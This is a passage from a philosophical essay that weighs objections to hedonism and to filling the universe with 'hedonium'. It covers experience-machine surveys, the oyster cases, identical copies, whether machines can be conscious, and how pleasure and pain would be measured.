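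The argument also has a gap. If every belief that knowledge is good comes from an unreliable source, we lack good evidence that knowledge is good, but this doesn't give us evidence that it isn't. One way to fill the gap is to prefer hedonism because it is the simpler theory. Nelson (2020), in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, also appeals to simplicity in defending hedonism about welfare, but only as a tiebreaker if hedonism otherwise does as well as its rivals. A lot therefore depends on how well hedonism answers the objections.

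### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank while it stimulated your brain, and you would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, even setting aside our duties to other people, who could plug in as well.

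The case is about what makes a life go well for the person living it. *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi, 2021) explains how philosophers use it to draw a conclusion about value. Life in the machine would feel better than ordinary life, yet people turn it down. Philosophers argue that the best explanation for this refusal is that people value contact with reality for its own sake, and that the best explanation for their valuing it is that it makes a life better. The argument fails if something else explains the refusal.

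De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, thinks that something other than reality matters. In a 2010 study, he reversed Nozick's question. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine a visitor telling them that their brains had been in an experience machine all along, by mistake. They could stay and forget the conversation, or return to their real lives. Some students learned nothing about those lives, some learned that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and others learned that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

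Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, argues that the earlier alternatives to Nozick's scenario have biases of their own. He tested Nozick's version on students and wrote a new one about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. The students had to say what would be best for Boris himself from now on.

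Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared a short version of Nozick's question with one about a daily pill that makes nearly all your experiences pleasant. Richard Rowland gave 81 people recruited online another version of the Boris story, in which Boris would be equally happy either way. The results below for the original, prison, Boris and pill versions come from Buscicchi's report of them.

| Version | Chose reality, or refused the pill |
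|---|---|
| Nozick's original scenario | 84% |
| Short version of Nozick's question | 71% |
| Reversed, real life unknown | 54% |
| Reversed, real life in Monaco | 50% |
| Reversed, real life in prison | 13% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | over 90% |
| Daily pill | 47% |

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that it best explains why people refuse to leave reality for Nozick's experience machine. Compared with Nozick's version, fewer people choose reality when they imagine that they already live in the machine, or when they choose for a stranger, whose situation they are less attached to.

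Status quo bias does weaken Nozick's argument, because at least some of the 84 per cent would probably have refused almost any change. But it doesn't show that reality is worthless. The prison result proves little, since someone who cares a great deal about reality might still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. When De Brigard's students knew nothing about their real lives, over half were willing to give up everything familiar for reality, the opposite of what we would expect from status quo bias. (If he divided the students evenly, each group had 24 people, and the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is one person.) And 45 per cent of Weijers's students chose reality for Boris, even though the machine had given him nearly all his best experiences. A hedonist has to say that these students were wrong about what was best for him, and status quo bias does little to explain why.

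Unlike the machine, the pill leaves people in contact with the world. Acceptance rose from 29 per cent for the machine to 53 per cent for the pill, as we would expect if losing contact with the world was part of what put people off. But a pill is also more familiar than a machine, and that alone might have raised acceptance.

People also don't always accept the terms of a thought experiment. Buscicchi reports that about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's test ignored something Nozick had stipulated, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. In a study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality made mistakes of this kind, compared with 39 per cent of the other participants who chose it.

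Rowland's result looks much worse for hedonism, since the two lives are equally good if only pleasure matters, but he gave people no way to answer that they were equal. Buscicchi, following Weijers, adds that even someone fairly confident in hedonism should pick reality here, because Boris loses nothing by it and it might be worth something. He calls this the freebie problem. It doesn't affect people who chose the real life because they judged it better rather than to hedge, but the survey doesn't show how many people did each.

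The experiments matter less for hedonium than their fame suggests, because Nozick's machine provides what feels like a full human life, with apparent friends and achievements, and hedonium might not provide even the illusion of these. Someone can believe that only experience matters and still think a rich experience is better than an equally pleasant blank one. If everybody were glad to plug in, that would support simulated people with happy lives. The case for hedonium would still need an argument that everything in their experience besides pleasure adds no value.

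### Haydn and the oyster

In his 1997 guidebook to Mill's utilitarianism, Roger Crisp imagines that you are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and die at 77. The alternative is the life of an oyster, which will feel only a mild, drowsy pleasure, like that of someone floating drunk in a warm bath. You ask for Haydn's life. The angel then offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

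Suppose that Haydn gets 100 units of pleasure a year for 77 years and the oyster gets a tenth of a unit a year. Haydn's total is 7,700, which the oyster passes after 77,000 years. If welfare is just the amount of pleasure, the oyster's life is better from then on, but most people would still choose Haydn's.

Hedonists can say that we are bad at imagining such long periods. We picture ourselves getting bored in the bath, which the oyster never does. The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart discussed a similar oyster in the 1920s and accepted that a long enough life of this kind would be better than any human one. Other hedonists agree with Mill that some pleasures are of higher quality, so that no amount of drowsiness could equal the pleasure of writing a symphony. But we can imagine a long series of pleasures between the two, each only slightly less fine than the one before. If no quantity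 of the lowest can match the highest, a slight drop in quality somewhere in the series must make a very large difference.

Hedonium might resemble Crisp's oysters more than the intense bliss people imagine. Its makers want the most pleasure for their energy, and nobody knows whether intense pleasure takes the least energy for its value. If a million faint pleasures took less energy than one strong pleasure of the same total value, a strict hedonist would fill the galaxy with the faint ones.

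Plato's *Philebus*, which Moore quotes against hedonism, contains an older oyster example that tests the case of intense bliss. Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would be content with a life of the greatest pleasures if he had no memory, no knowledge and no awareness that he was enjoying himself. Socrates says this would be the life of an oyster or some other shellfish, and Protarchus has no answer. A hedonist could reply that Protarchus is comparing the two lives from outside, as a man who has a memory and would miss it, while the shellfish misses nothing.

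### Wholes and their parts

Hedonists often point out that a life without any pleasure, however learned and successful, seems to have little value. Moore denied that this shows pleasure is what makes a life good, because he held that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic.

We can't tell what a part is worth by itself from how much value is lost when it is removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some pleasure has a value of 2 by itself, that understanding a piece of music has a value of 1 by itself, and that enjoying the music with understanding has a value of 10. The combination adds 7 that belongs to neither part. Removing the pleasure lowers the value from 10 to 1, a loss of 9, and removing the understanding lowers it from 10 to 2, a loss of 8. Both losses include the 7 that the combination adds, so they total 17, though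 the whole was worth only 10.

One complaint about Moore's principle is that it lets a philosopher defend almost any judgement about a whole by saying that its parts combine well. The complaint is fair, and the principle gives no method for finding the extra 7. But a hedonist who says that the extra is always zero is making a claim about every possible combination, and she needs an argument for it too.

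Derek Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that hedonists and objective list theorists may each have half the truth. On this view, what is good for someone is enjoying things that are worth enjoying, and either the pleasure or the worthwhile things without the other would have little or no value. The difference between little value and none hardly matters for ordinary purposes, but it matters a great deal when judging a proposal to fill a galaxy with pleasure and nothing else. Moore thought that even intense pleasure had at most slight value by itself.

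### Many values

Writers on artificial intelligence have made a related objection. In the essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts and that losing even one of them could ruin the future. For example, a civilisation that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might find the best experience it could and replay it for ever. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm imagine an immensely powerful genie that carries out its instructions literally. They argue that we wouldn't want the result of telling it to maximise pleasure, or to follow any of the other simple moral theories people have proposed. They also cite neuroscience research that found that wanting something and enjoying it involve partly separate brain processes.

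If this is a claim about what people want, it is convincing. Responses to Nozick's experience machine suggest that people want things besides pleasure, even after we allow for the biases, and a powerful system that ignored those wants would probably make a world that most people would hate. That is a good reason not to build such a system, but it is not a reason to think hedonism is false, since people can want things that aren't good, and hedonists already believe that they often do.

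The same writers might instead be claiming that a universe of hedonium would lack things of real value. To infer this from facts about what humans want, we need a further premise, such as that the good is whatever we would want if we knew more and thought more carefully. Yudkowsky's view of morality is close to this. A hedonist can reject the premise, or she can accept it and predict that careful thought would leave us wanting only pleasure, though she would need evidence for such a surprising prediction.

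Yudkowsky's conclusion that the good is fragile requires that there are many goods and that they depend on one another, so that friendship, say, loses most of its worth when every conversation is the same. If goods simply add up, a future that lost one of them would still have the rest. Moore's organic wholes are one way goods could depend on one another.

### Lopsided lives

Pluralists, who think that there are several basic goods, also face a difficulty. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, imagines someone who has no pleasure and a great deal of pain, but unlimited knowledge, friendship and rationality. It is hard to believe that adding enough knowledge could make such a life better than any given human life. Hedonists can easily agree, since they think the life is bad, but pluralists need a way to limit how good it can get.

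He might set a threshold of pain, below which extra knowledge can improve a life without limit and above which it can't. But if two lives fall just on either side of the threshold, adding the same enormous amount of knowledge to both makes one enormously better than the other, although they differ only slightly in pain. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity and finds it very implausible. Saying that the threshold is vague doesn't help much, because on some leading theories of vagueness there is still a sharp line somewhere.

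The pluralist could instead cap how much knowledge and other goods besides pleasure can add to any life. Pummer illustrates this with painless lives that contain equal amounts of pleasure, setting the cap at 1,000. Going from 5 units of the other goods to 200 raises their contribution from 300 to 999. Going from 500 units to 20 million raises it from 999.99 to 999.999. It seems odd that adding 195 units should matter so much more than adding nearly 20 million.

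Hedonium is the reverse of this life, with vast pleasure and none of the other goods. Pummer raises some comparable cases, such as a life with no rationality, but leaves open whether they are as troublesome. The same structure of argument applies to hedonium. A pluralist who wants to say that no amount of bare bliss could be better than a good human life can require a minimum of knowledge, but then a tiny amount of knowledge will make an enormous difference to a life's value. He can cap the contribution of pleasure, but then a further million years of bliss will add almost no value. Or he can accept that enough bliss is better than any human life, which concedes much of what the advocate of hedonium wanted.

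On another view, close to Parfit's suggestion, each moment of pleasure is good only in proportion to the understanding or affection that comes with it. This view has no threshold, because the value falls smoothly to zero as these do, and no cap, because more pleasure of the right kind always makes a life better. It implies that adding pleasure to a mind that understands nothing would make it no better off, but someone who holds the view can explain why. The more serious problem is that mice and newborn babies understand very little, and it is hard to believe that their pleasures are worth almost nothing.

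Hedonists don't entirely escape the dilemma. If they want to say that the life of Crisp's oyster can never be as good as Haydn's, however long it lasts, they too need a threshold or a cap. Pummer thinks they should accept that a long enough oyster life would be better, because it is more obvious that lasting longer makes a pleasure better than that a faint pleasure has limited value. Pummer may be right, but the hedonist would then be accepting a conclusion most people find absurd in order to keep a simple theory, and a pluralist can do much the same by accepting a cap.

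### Hedonium as one good among several

None of this refutes hedonism, but the positive arguments for it aren't strong enough to persuade a pluralist. The invented scores for the four futures show roughly what happens to the case for hedonium if pleasure is one good among several. A star's worth of bliss had 1,000 units of pleasure, while a star's worth of rich lives had 100 units of pleasure and 500 of knowledge and friendship.

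If the goods add up, most of the case for hedonium still holds. Rich lives are better only if a unit of knowledge or friendship is worth more than 1.8 units of pleasure. If hedonium were a thousand times as efficient as ordinary happy lives, it would score 100,000, and a unit of knowledge or friendship would have to be worth nearly 200 units of pleasure for rich lives to match it.

Suppose next that, as Moore thought, pleasure loses most of its value when it comes with nothing else. If the choice is between 1,000 units of bliss and 600 units from rich lives, the rich lives are better if bare pleasure loses more than 40 per cent of its value. Against 100,000 units of bliss, they are better only if it loses more than 99.4 per cent. Pleasure of "slight value" may therefore still outweigh rich lives if there is enough of it, so anyone who thinks that a mouse's enjoyment is worth something has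 to say how much. The case for bliss fails however much of it there is only if bare pleasure is worth nothing, or if adding more of it eventually stops adding value.

The outcome also depends on whether the goods multiply within each life or across the whole universe. If they multiply within each life, hedonium still scores zero and should get none of the star's resources. But if what matters is the universe's total pleasure multiplied by its total knowledge and friendship, wherever each occurs, the best plan is a mixture. With the original scores, four ninths of the resources should go to hedonium and the rest to rich lives. If hedonium were a thousand times as efficient as ordinary happy lives, its share would rise to just under half.

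## Whether value lies in experiences or in lives

Someone can accept that pleasure is the only good thing and still object to hedonium. She might think pleasure is good only when it belongs to someone with a life, meaning someone who remembers a past and has plans for a future. Hedonium might contain nobody like that. The case for hedonium therefore also depends on the second of the seven commitments, that pleasure counts wherever it occurs.

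### How pleasure and happy lives could separate

Jared Riggs argues against this claim in the essay *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*. At present, the only things that feel pleasure are creatures with lives, so the only way to get more pleasure is to improve those lives or create more of them. Aiming at pleasure and aiming at happy lives therefore lead to much the same decisions. ("Happy lives" here is shorthand for the total happiness in lives, since 900 billion ecstatic lives may be better than a trillion fairly happy ones.)

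Engineers might be able to produce pleasure without the life that would normally lead to it. Riggs imagines simulating a man who is about to propose to his girlfriend, letting him hear her say yes, and then running that moment again and again. Their two years together might have given him an average of 1 unit of pleasure a second, and hearing her say yes might give him 10. If every second takes the same amount of computation, the loop produces ten times as much pleasure as the relationship would for the same total computation. Someone would first have to work out the man's state of mind, including his memories of her, but only once.

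Giving simulated people company might also produce less happiness than using the same computing to run more people alone. Riggs compares a simulated society to an online game that slows down in a crowd because every player's computer has to keep track of everyone nearby. As an invented example, suppose that simulating a person alone takes 1 unit of computing, and that each other person she has to keep in mind adds a hundredth of a unit. In a community of 1,000 where everybody knows everybody, each person takes about 11 units, so company would have to make people eleven times as happy to justify the extra computing. But few people know a thousand others well. If each person had ten friends, she would need only 10 per cent more computing than a person alone, and friendship could easily raise her happiness by more than that.

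A hedonist who commented on the essay expects the best future to contain large, connected minds with very rich experiences rather than loops, because he thinks the happiness a mind can feel rises faster than the computing power it uses. If pleasure grew as the 1.5 power of computing, for example, one mind with 100 units of computing would feel 1,000 units of pleasure, while 100 separate minds with 1 unit each would feel 100 between them. If it grew only as the square root, the large mind would feel just 10. The commenter offers no evidence for the first rate over the second. Even if he is right, the large minds might not live anything like human lives. Riggs points out that evolution did not select for as much pleasure as possible, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if lives like ours were the most efficient way to produce it.

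### Whether a fact about consciousness could help

A hedonist might reply that pleasure can't exist apart from a life, because only a conscious being can feel pleasure. Perhaps consciousness also requires beliefs, plans or a sense of oneself as lasting through time. If so, hedonium would have to consist of beings somewhat like us.

Riggs thinks this reply misses the point even if it is true. Suppose the hedonist agrees that if bare pleasure were possible, it would be a mistake to fill the universe with it instead of happy lives. She has then admitted that pleasure isn't what fundamentally matters to her. Riggs compares her to someone who thinks that GDP is valuable in itself. A critic describes a case in which GDP rises but people are worse off. If the believer agrees that we shouldn't pursue GDP in that case, it doesn't help to add that the case will never arise.

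The comparison works against a hedonist who makes the admission. But almost everyone would make it about GDP, because hardly anyone values GDP for its own sake, while a convinced hedonist wouldn't make it about pleasure. Some people will realise from the argument that they were never really hedonists, but it won't change a convinced hedonist's mind.

Riggs also assumes that whether pleasure needs a life is a contingent matter. A hedonist might say that pleasure with nobody to feel it is impossible in principle, and that our reactions to impossible cases should carry little weight. It is plausible that pleasure is impossible without somebody to feel it, but much less plausible that it is impossible without plans or a long memory. A subject that lasted for one second would be enough for hedonium.

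Riggs suggests that people who care about lives should make lives part of their values rather than rely on a theory of consciousness that might be wrong. This is sensible advice for people who already value lives, but it gives hedonists no reason to join them, because a belief isn't more likely to be true just because it is safer to hold.

### Accepting the conclusion, or requiring a life

Riggs imagines learning that the densest possible pleasure is an excitable butterfly's as it sips nectar from a marigold, and says this would be no reason to fill the universe with copies of that pleasure. A hedonist can disagree and say that caring about lives was a good rule of thumb when every pleasure was part of a life. Utilitarians often say something similar about wanting to avoid doing harm oneself, which they consider a useful habit that sometimes leads people astray. But the hedonist should then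 stop arguing for the future she favours by describing the friendships and works of art in it.

Another reply is that pleasure has value only as part of a life. Riggs accepts that this avoids the problem, but thinks it makes hedonism less plausible, because whatever explains why pleasure needs a life around it may suggest that something else about lives is valuable too. An objective list theorist has less trouble here. Riggs says in a reply to a comment that it is fairly easy to hold that knowledge is valuable in humans but not in large language models, and harder to hold that pleasure is valuable in a human but not in a momentary copy of one.

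The requirements for having a life also have to be set at the right level. If a life needs only some memory and a few seconds of continuity, mice have lives, but engineers could add these features to hedonium with few extra resources. Requiring plans, friendships and a sense of one's own history would exclude hedonium, but the pleasures of mice and newborn babies would then count for nothing, which is even harder to believe than that they count for little.

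The view that an experience matters only as part of a life is less plausible for pain than for pleasure. Suppose engineers could loop a moment of agony in a mind with no past or plans. It is hard to believe that the agony would be harmless just because it wasn't part of a life. If it would be bad, anyone who denies that bliss in such a mind would be good has to explain the difference.

Changing the theory of welfare doesn't obviously help. Riggs thinks preference utilitarians face the problem too, because designers could make agents whose wants are easy to satisfy and don't include a wish to go on existing.

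### People as containers

A third reply is that pleasure matters only because it is good for the individual who feels it. Philosophers have mostly discussed this idea in response to an older complaint that utilitarians treat people as containers for something else of value. The best-known image of the complaint is Peter Singer's. He wrote that, on the total view, it is as if it doesn't matter when one container breaks, so long as its contents can be poured into another without spilling. Chappell (2015) argues in *Value Receptacles* that the complaint applies to crude forms of utilitarianism but not to a better form.

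Part of the complaint is about why pain and pleasure matter. Suppose Bob is in agony, and a utilitarian relieves it because she wants there to be less pain in the universe. That this is good for Bob is a side effect. Chappell calls her view utility fundamentalism and agrees that it is perverse. Another utilitarian relieves the pain because it is bad for Bob. The two would part company if they somehow became convinced that a certain pain was good for him, since the first would still want to get rid of it and the second wouldn't. (Chappell calls the second view welfarism, but it goes further than Sen's definition, which doesn't specify why welfare matters.)

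The rest of the complaint is about whether people are interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie, who has two poison victims and enough antidote for one. Total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels indifferent, as she would between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks this is a serious moral mistake, because Connie values only the total and treats each person as a means of adding to it. He proposes that each person's welfare is a separate good. Someone who valued people this way would be torn between the victims, because she would have an equally strong reason to save each. Nobody regrets investing $5 to get $10, but if she harmed one person to give another a larger benefit, she would still regret the harm for that person's sake.

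*Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell, 2018) responds to Seth Lazar, who suspects that nobody could, like Connie, value total welfare for its own sake without also valuing each person's welfare for its own sake. Lazar says that total welfare just is everyone's welfare taken together, so anyone who values the total in this way must value each person's welfare in this way too. One of Chappell's earlier examples suggests otherwise. If he is offered a massage for either foot, he doesn't care which, as long as it is equally pleasant. He values pleasure for its own sake, but he doesn't value left-foot pleasure and right-foot pleasure as two separate ends. Connie regards different people's welfare in the same way.

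Chappell's answer is convincing as an account of how a utilitarian should feel about people. But it is a very weak objection to hedonium, because a utilitarian who values each person separately and gives everyone equal weight still ranks outcomes in the same order as Connie. Insisting that pleasure must be good for someone doesn't help much either, because a mind that exists for one second may be someone for that second. Chappell doesn't decide whether a person's welfare at each moment matters for its own sake or only as part of her welfare over her whole life, but a one-second mind has a whole life too. In the discussion of *Equal vs Identical Value* (Chappell, 2009), a reader called Pablo points out that a utilitarian can care that experiences belong to people without caring which people have them. Such a utilitarian doesn't see people as mere containers, but can still think them replaceable.

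Chappell finds merely possible people the hardest case, because we can't want something for the sake of a particular person who will never exist. He suggests that we can still have a separate wish for each possible good, for example that Bill has a happy child and that Max does, and regret whichever doesn't happen. He is less sure about remote cases, such as whether the hundredth child born in 2500 will be a boy or a girl, where indifference may be the only natural response. If so, he says, every moral theory has to accept that indifference. Before anyone builds hedonium, all its minds are merely possible, and if they are to be exactly alike, it is hard to see how anyone could have a separate wish for each.

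### Whether a perfect copy adds anything

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) argues that engineers who make simulated people by scanning brains will probably make a great many copies, because copying one scan is likely to be much cheaper than scanning a new brain each time. Suppose a scan costs 1,000 units, running a simulated life costs 1 unit, and the budget is a million units. The engineers can then run 999 different lives or 999,000 copies of one life. Kent assumes that the simulations have no contact with the outside world and use the same random numbers, so every copy goes through exactly the same events. The life need not be lonely, because the engineers could copy a whole community through many generations. Copying is therefore as much of an issue for someone who wants a universe of happy lives as for someone who wants hedonium.

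Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences that feel the same or only one experience. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. He sets aside whether there are two people, since one person might have two experiences, or two people might share one.

Bostrom gives several arguments for Duplication. If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in agony creates no more agony, and torturing someone does no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already exists elsewhere. This is hard to believe. And if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. On Unification, nothing we did could then cause any pain or pleasure, because all of it would exist anyway.

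Bostrom also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. Scientists measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a universe large enough to contain every possible observation, a few observers will wrongly measure 3.1. On Duplication, our reading is good evidence because far more observers get 2.7 than 3.1 if the true figure is 2.7. On Unification, each possible experience occurs only once however many brains have it, so accurate readings needn't outnumber mistaken ones.

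Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff imagines you and a duplicate of yourself lying side by side, unconscious, while someone swaps the matching parts of your bodies bit by bit. No single swap seems to move you to the other side, yet by the end you seem to have changed places. Zuboff concludes that you were in both places all along. Bostrom replies that there can be two streams of experience throughout, whatever we say about who has them. This reply seems right, because we can't work out how many experiences there are from a puzzle about where a person is.

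The table shows what each view implies for the engineers with a million units to use, if every life contains 10 units of pleasure. On the view in the last row, copies are separate experiences, but each further copy is worth half as much as the one before.

| View | 999,000 copies of one life | 999 different lives |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication, all copies worth the same | 9,990,000 | 9,990 |
| Unification | 10 | 9,990 |
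| Duplication, each copy worth half the last | Just under 20 | 9,990 |

On Unification, a galaxy of identical minds is worth no more than one of them. Repeating an experience in a loop adds no value either, because Bostrom takes Unification to cover experiences at different times. The engineers could get round this by making each copy see a slightly different shade of blue. The experiences would no longer be identical, and the total would rise from 10 to nearly 10 million with very little extra effort. Unification therefore gives a hedonist a reason to avoid exact copies but little reason to avoid hedonium.

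*The Ethics of Copying Conscious States and the Many Worlds* describes an "Ignore-Copies view", on which the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined and so can't matter. Bostrom illustrates the difficulty of counting with a computer that runs a conscious mind. Engineers split it into two computers running the same program by inserting insulation down the middle of every wire and component. If the insulation starts out too thin to block any current and gradually thickens, there may be no point at which one mind becomes two. Bostrom concludes that the quantity of an experience can be a fraction. A computer with unreliable parts that happened to run perfectly might support, say, 0.85 of a mind, which would feel like a whole one. If he is right, the difficulty of counting is no reason to ignore copies, because a quantity that varies by degrees can still matter.

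### Whether variety is good in itself

It is easy to confuse the number of experiences with their value. A commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks which of these explains the feeling that extra copies don't matter much. Someone with that feeling might believe in Unification, the view that identical copies share a single experience, or might think there are two experiences that aren't twice as valuable as one.

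Pain distinguishes Unification from merely valuing variety. Unification implies that a second, identical agony adds nothing. Someone who merely values variety can hold that repeated bliss is worth less and less while every repeated agony is as bad as the first. She would need to explain why repetition affects only good things, but she need not accept that copying a tortured mind is harmless.

Bramble (2016) argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* that variety matters within a single life, because a pleasure adds nothing to someone's lifetime welfare if it feels the same as one she has already had. He uses this claim to explain, in part, why most people think that the life of Fred Feldman's character Porky isn't very good for him, however long it lasts. Porky spends many happy years having sex with pigs and has no friends and no other pleasures. He soon runs out of new pleasures,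 whereas love, learning and art keep supplying them. Bramble allows that someone who enjoys the same coffee every morning can still benefit from it, because it may taste subtly different in new company, and even an exactly repeated pleasure can refresh her for new ones.

On Bramble's view, Riggs's looped proposal would be worth nothing to the man after the first time. But Bramble is writing about what makes one life go well, and his view gives no reason against creating a billion short-lived minds that each feel the same pleasure once, since the pleasure would be new to each of them. If the welfare of new minds adds up, a designer who agreed with Bramble could replace the loop with a rapid succession of separate minds and lose very little value.

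In *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019), Timmerman and Pereira pose a dilemma for Bramble's claim that repeated pleasures add nothing to the value of a life. If repeated pains still count, he has to treat pleasures and pains very differently and accept implausible advice about how to live the best life. If repeated pains count for nothing too, an eternity of pleasure can be no better for someone than an eternity of suffering. This would be so if two people had each felt every kind of pleasure and pain, and one then had bliss for ever while the other had agony for ever, with neither feeling anything new. This is a serious problem for the claim that repeats add nothing. Someone who says only that repeated pleasures add less than new ones can avoid the second problem by counting every repeated pain in full, but she still has to explain why repetition matters for pleasures and not for pains.

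One way to value variety between lives is to let the value of a new mind depend on how much it differs from existing minds, so that near-copies add a little and very different minds add a lot. This avoids the sudden jump in value when engineers change a shade of blue. But it means that your life would be worth less if someone very like you lived in a distant galaxy, even though neither of you would ever know about the other.

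A welfarist who accepts Duplication can't prefer different minds for the sake of variety, because a copy is no worse off for being a copy. If copying a mind takes even slightly fewer resources than creating a different one, she should use the resources saved to make more copies.

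## What must be true of consciousness and the measurement of pleasure

Copies of a blissful mind can add value only if the original feels something. The case for hedonium therefore depends on the third of the seven commitments, that engineers can produce and measure pleasure, which ethics can't establish.

### Whether computers can feel

Theories of consciousness disagree about computers largely because they disagree about which feature of the brain matters. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes its content available to many systems at once, such as memory, planning and speech. This doesn't require neurons, so a computer with the right architecture could be conscious. According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on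 how a system's physical parts affect one another. An ordinary computer could therefore simulate a brain perfectly and have almost no consciousness, because its chips aren't connected the way neurons are. The philosopher John Searle thought that consciousness depends on the biology of the brain, and that simulating a brain doesn't produce feelings, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet.

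This is hard to settle by experiment. Researchers can compare people's brain activity when they notice a picture and when they don't, but every participant has a global workspace, densely connected neurons and a living body, so the experiments can't show which of these a machine would need in order to be conscious.

Hedonium raises a harder version of the problem than simulated people do. A faithful simulation of a brain copies everything the brain computes, whereas the shortcuts that Bostrom describes remove much of it. The more they remove, the less the result resembles the only things we know can feel. If global workspace theory is true, a mind without memory, language or planning may have too few systems left for information to be widely available among them. Replacing a computation with a stored answer may preserve the result but remove the process that felt like something.

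If the designers are wrong about consciousness, they might fill the universe with machinery that was built to feel bliss but feels nothing. Making more of this hedonium wouldn't reduce the risk, because if one piece feels nothing, every identical piece feels nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hedonium would yield a thousand times as much pleasure as happy biological people would from the same resources, but has only a 10 per cent chance of feeling anything. Its expected yield is still a hundred times theirs, so someone who maximised expected pleasure would build it and accept a 90 per cent chance of a universe without pleasure. They could reduce the chance of total failure by using several designs, or by making some of the hedonium from living brain tissue, but if these were less efficient, the expected total would fall.

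### Pleasure and pain per joule

Shulman's estimate of how good a galaxy's future would be depends on two measures of efficiency. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, H is the number of hedons, or units of pleasure, that hedonium produces per joule of energy, and D is the number of units of pain that dolorium produces per joule. The net value of the future is then roughly

H × (energy spent on hedonium) − D × (energy spent on dolorium).

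Suppose we expect a civilisation to spend 3 joules on hedonium for every joule it spends on dolorium. If H and D are both 1, the net value is 3 − 1 = 2. If H is 1 and D is 5, the net value is 3 − 5 = −2, and the future is bad overall even though most of the energy went into pleasure.

Shulman's default assumption is that H = D. He argues that if a feeling needs connections to memory, decision-making or conscious reflection, pleasure and pain need them equally. He recognises that the worst pains people feel may be stronger than their best pleasures, but thinks this reflects what was useful to our ancestors. An animal loses far more offspring through a fatal injury than it is likely to gain from one act of sex, so evolution would have favoured making injury hurt more than sex pleases. The designers of hedonium would not have to motivate an animal to survive and breed, so they would set pleasure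 to its maximum.

The writer Gwern objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so we might expect more painful mental states than pleasant ones. He added that pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves, while pleasure seems hard to induce. Shulman replied that he had already set aside arguments of this kind. Gwern then said his point was about entropy, a measure of disorder. If pleasure requires an orderly state and pain a disorderly one, pleasure will always take more resources to create and maintain. Shulman answered that pain goes with disorder in animals because evolution attached it to bodies that were working badly, and that an artificial mind needn't link the two. Nerves can also detect damage in one place, but what is good for an animal is harder to identify, which would explain why pain is easier to trigger.

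Gwern's last point was that if artificial minds have goals for the outside world and accurate information about it, satisfying those goals takes as much order as arranging the world to match them. This is a good objection to the claim that a universe of satisfied preferences would take little order, but hedonium needn't have any goals for the outside world.

Shulman has the stronger argument, but he has shown only that evidence from animals doesn't establish that D is greater than H. To conclude that D and H are equal, he needs a reason to think that similar machinery produces similar amounts of pleasure and pain, and we don't know what produces either.

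He also thought that the future would look good to a hedonistic utilitarian if we expected moderately more hedonium than dolorium. A commenter called Hedonic Treader doubted that the two amounts are independent. If powerful groups want hedonium, their rivals can extort resources from them by threatening to make dolorium. If nobody powerful cares about pleasure, neither may exist in large quantities.

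### What a unit of pleasure would be

Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody can assess whether H = D without knowing what the units are. He compares this question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We could call the units "fearons" and "pridons", but we still wouldn't know how much fear counts as one fearon, or whether one fearon is as much as one pridon.

If we are unsure how pleasure and suffering compare, our choice of unit can change whether the future looks good or bad. Suppose equal amounts of energy go into hedonium and dolorium, which produce H units of pleasure and D units of suffering per unit of energy. Suppose also that we think D is equally likely to be ten times H or a tenth of H. If we set H at 1, D is either 10 or 0.1, which averages 5.05, so the expected value of H − D is −4.05. If we set D at 1 instead, H averages 5.05 and the expected value is +4.05.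 Both calculations use the same probabilities and differ only in which quantity we hold fixed.

One proposal is to define a unit of pleasure or pain as a just noticeable difference, the smallest change that someone can detect. Knutsson says this is imprecise even for people and more so for fish, and that it is especially unclear what would count as a noticeable difference for optimised hardware. Designers might build hardware that registered an enormous number of tiny differences without seeming to feel anything very strongly, and some of us would think the count overstated how much pleasure it felt.

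Noticeable steps may also differ in size. According to Weber's law, people notice changes in a stimulus by proportion, so someone who can't tell 100 grams from 105 can't tell 200 from 210 either. In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) offers two explanations. The senses may compress what they receive, in which case each noticeable step could be an equal step in experience. Or the experience itself may grow in proportion to the stimulus, and we only notice proportional changes in it. He thinks the second is nearer the truth for pleasure and pain. If he is right, and each step makes a pleasure 10 per cent more intense, 48 steps make it nearly 100 times as intense and 96 steps make it more than 9,000 times as intense, even though the second increase is only twice the first when counted in steps.

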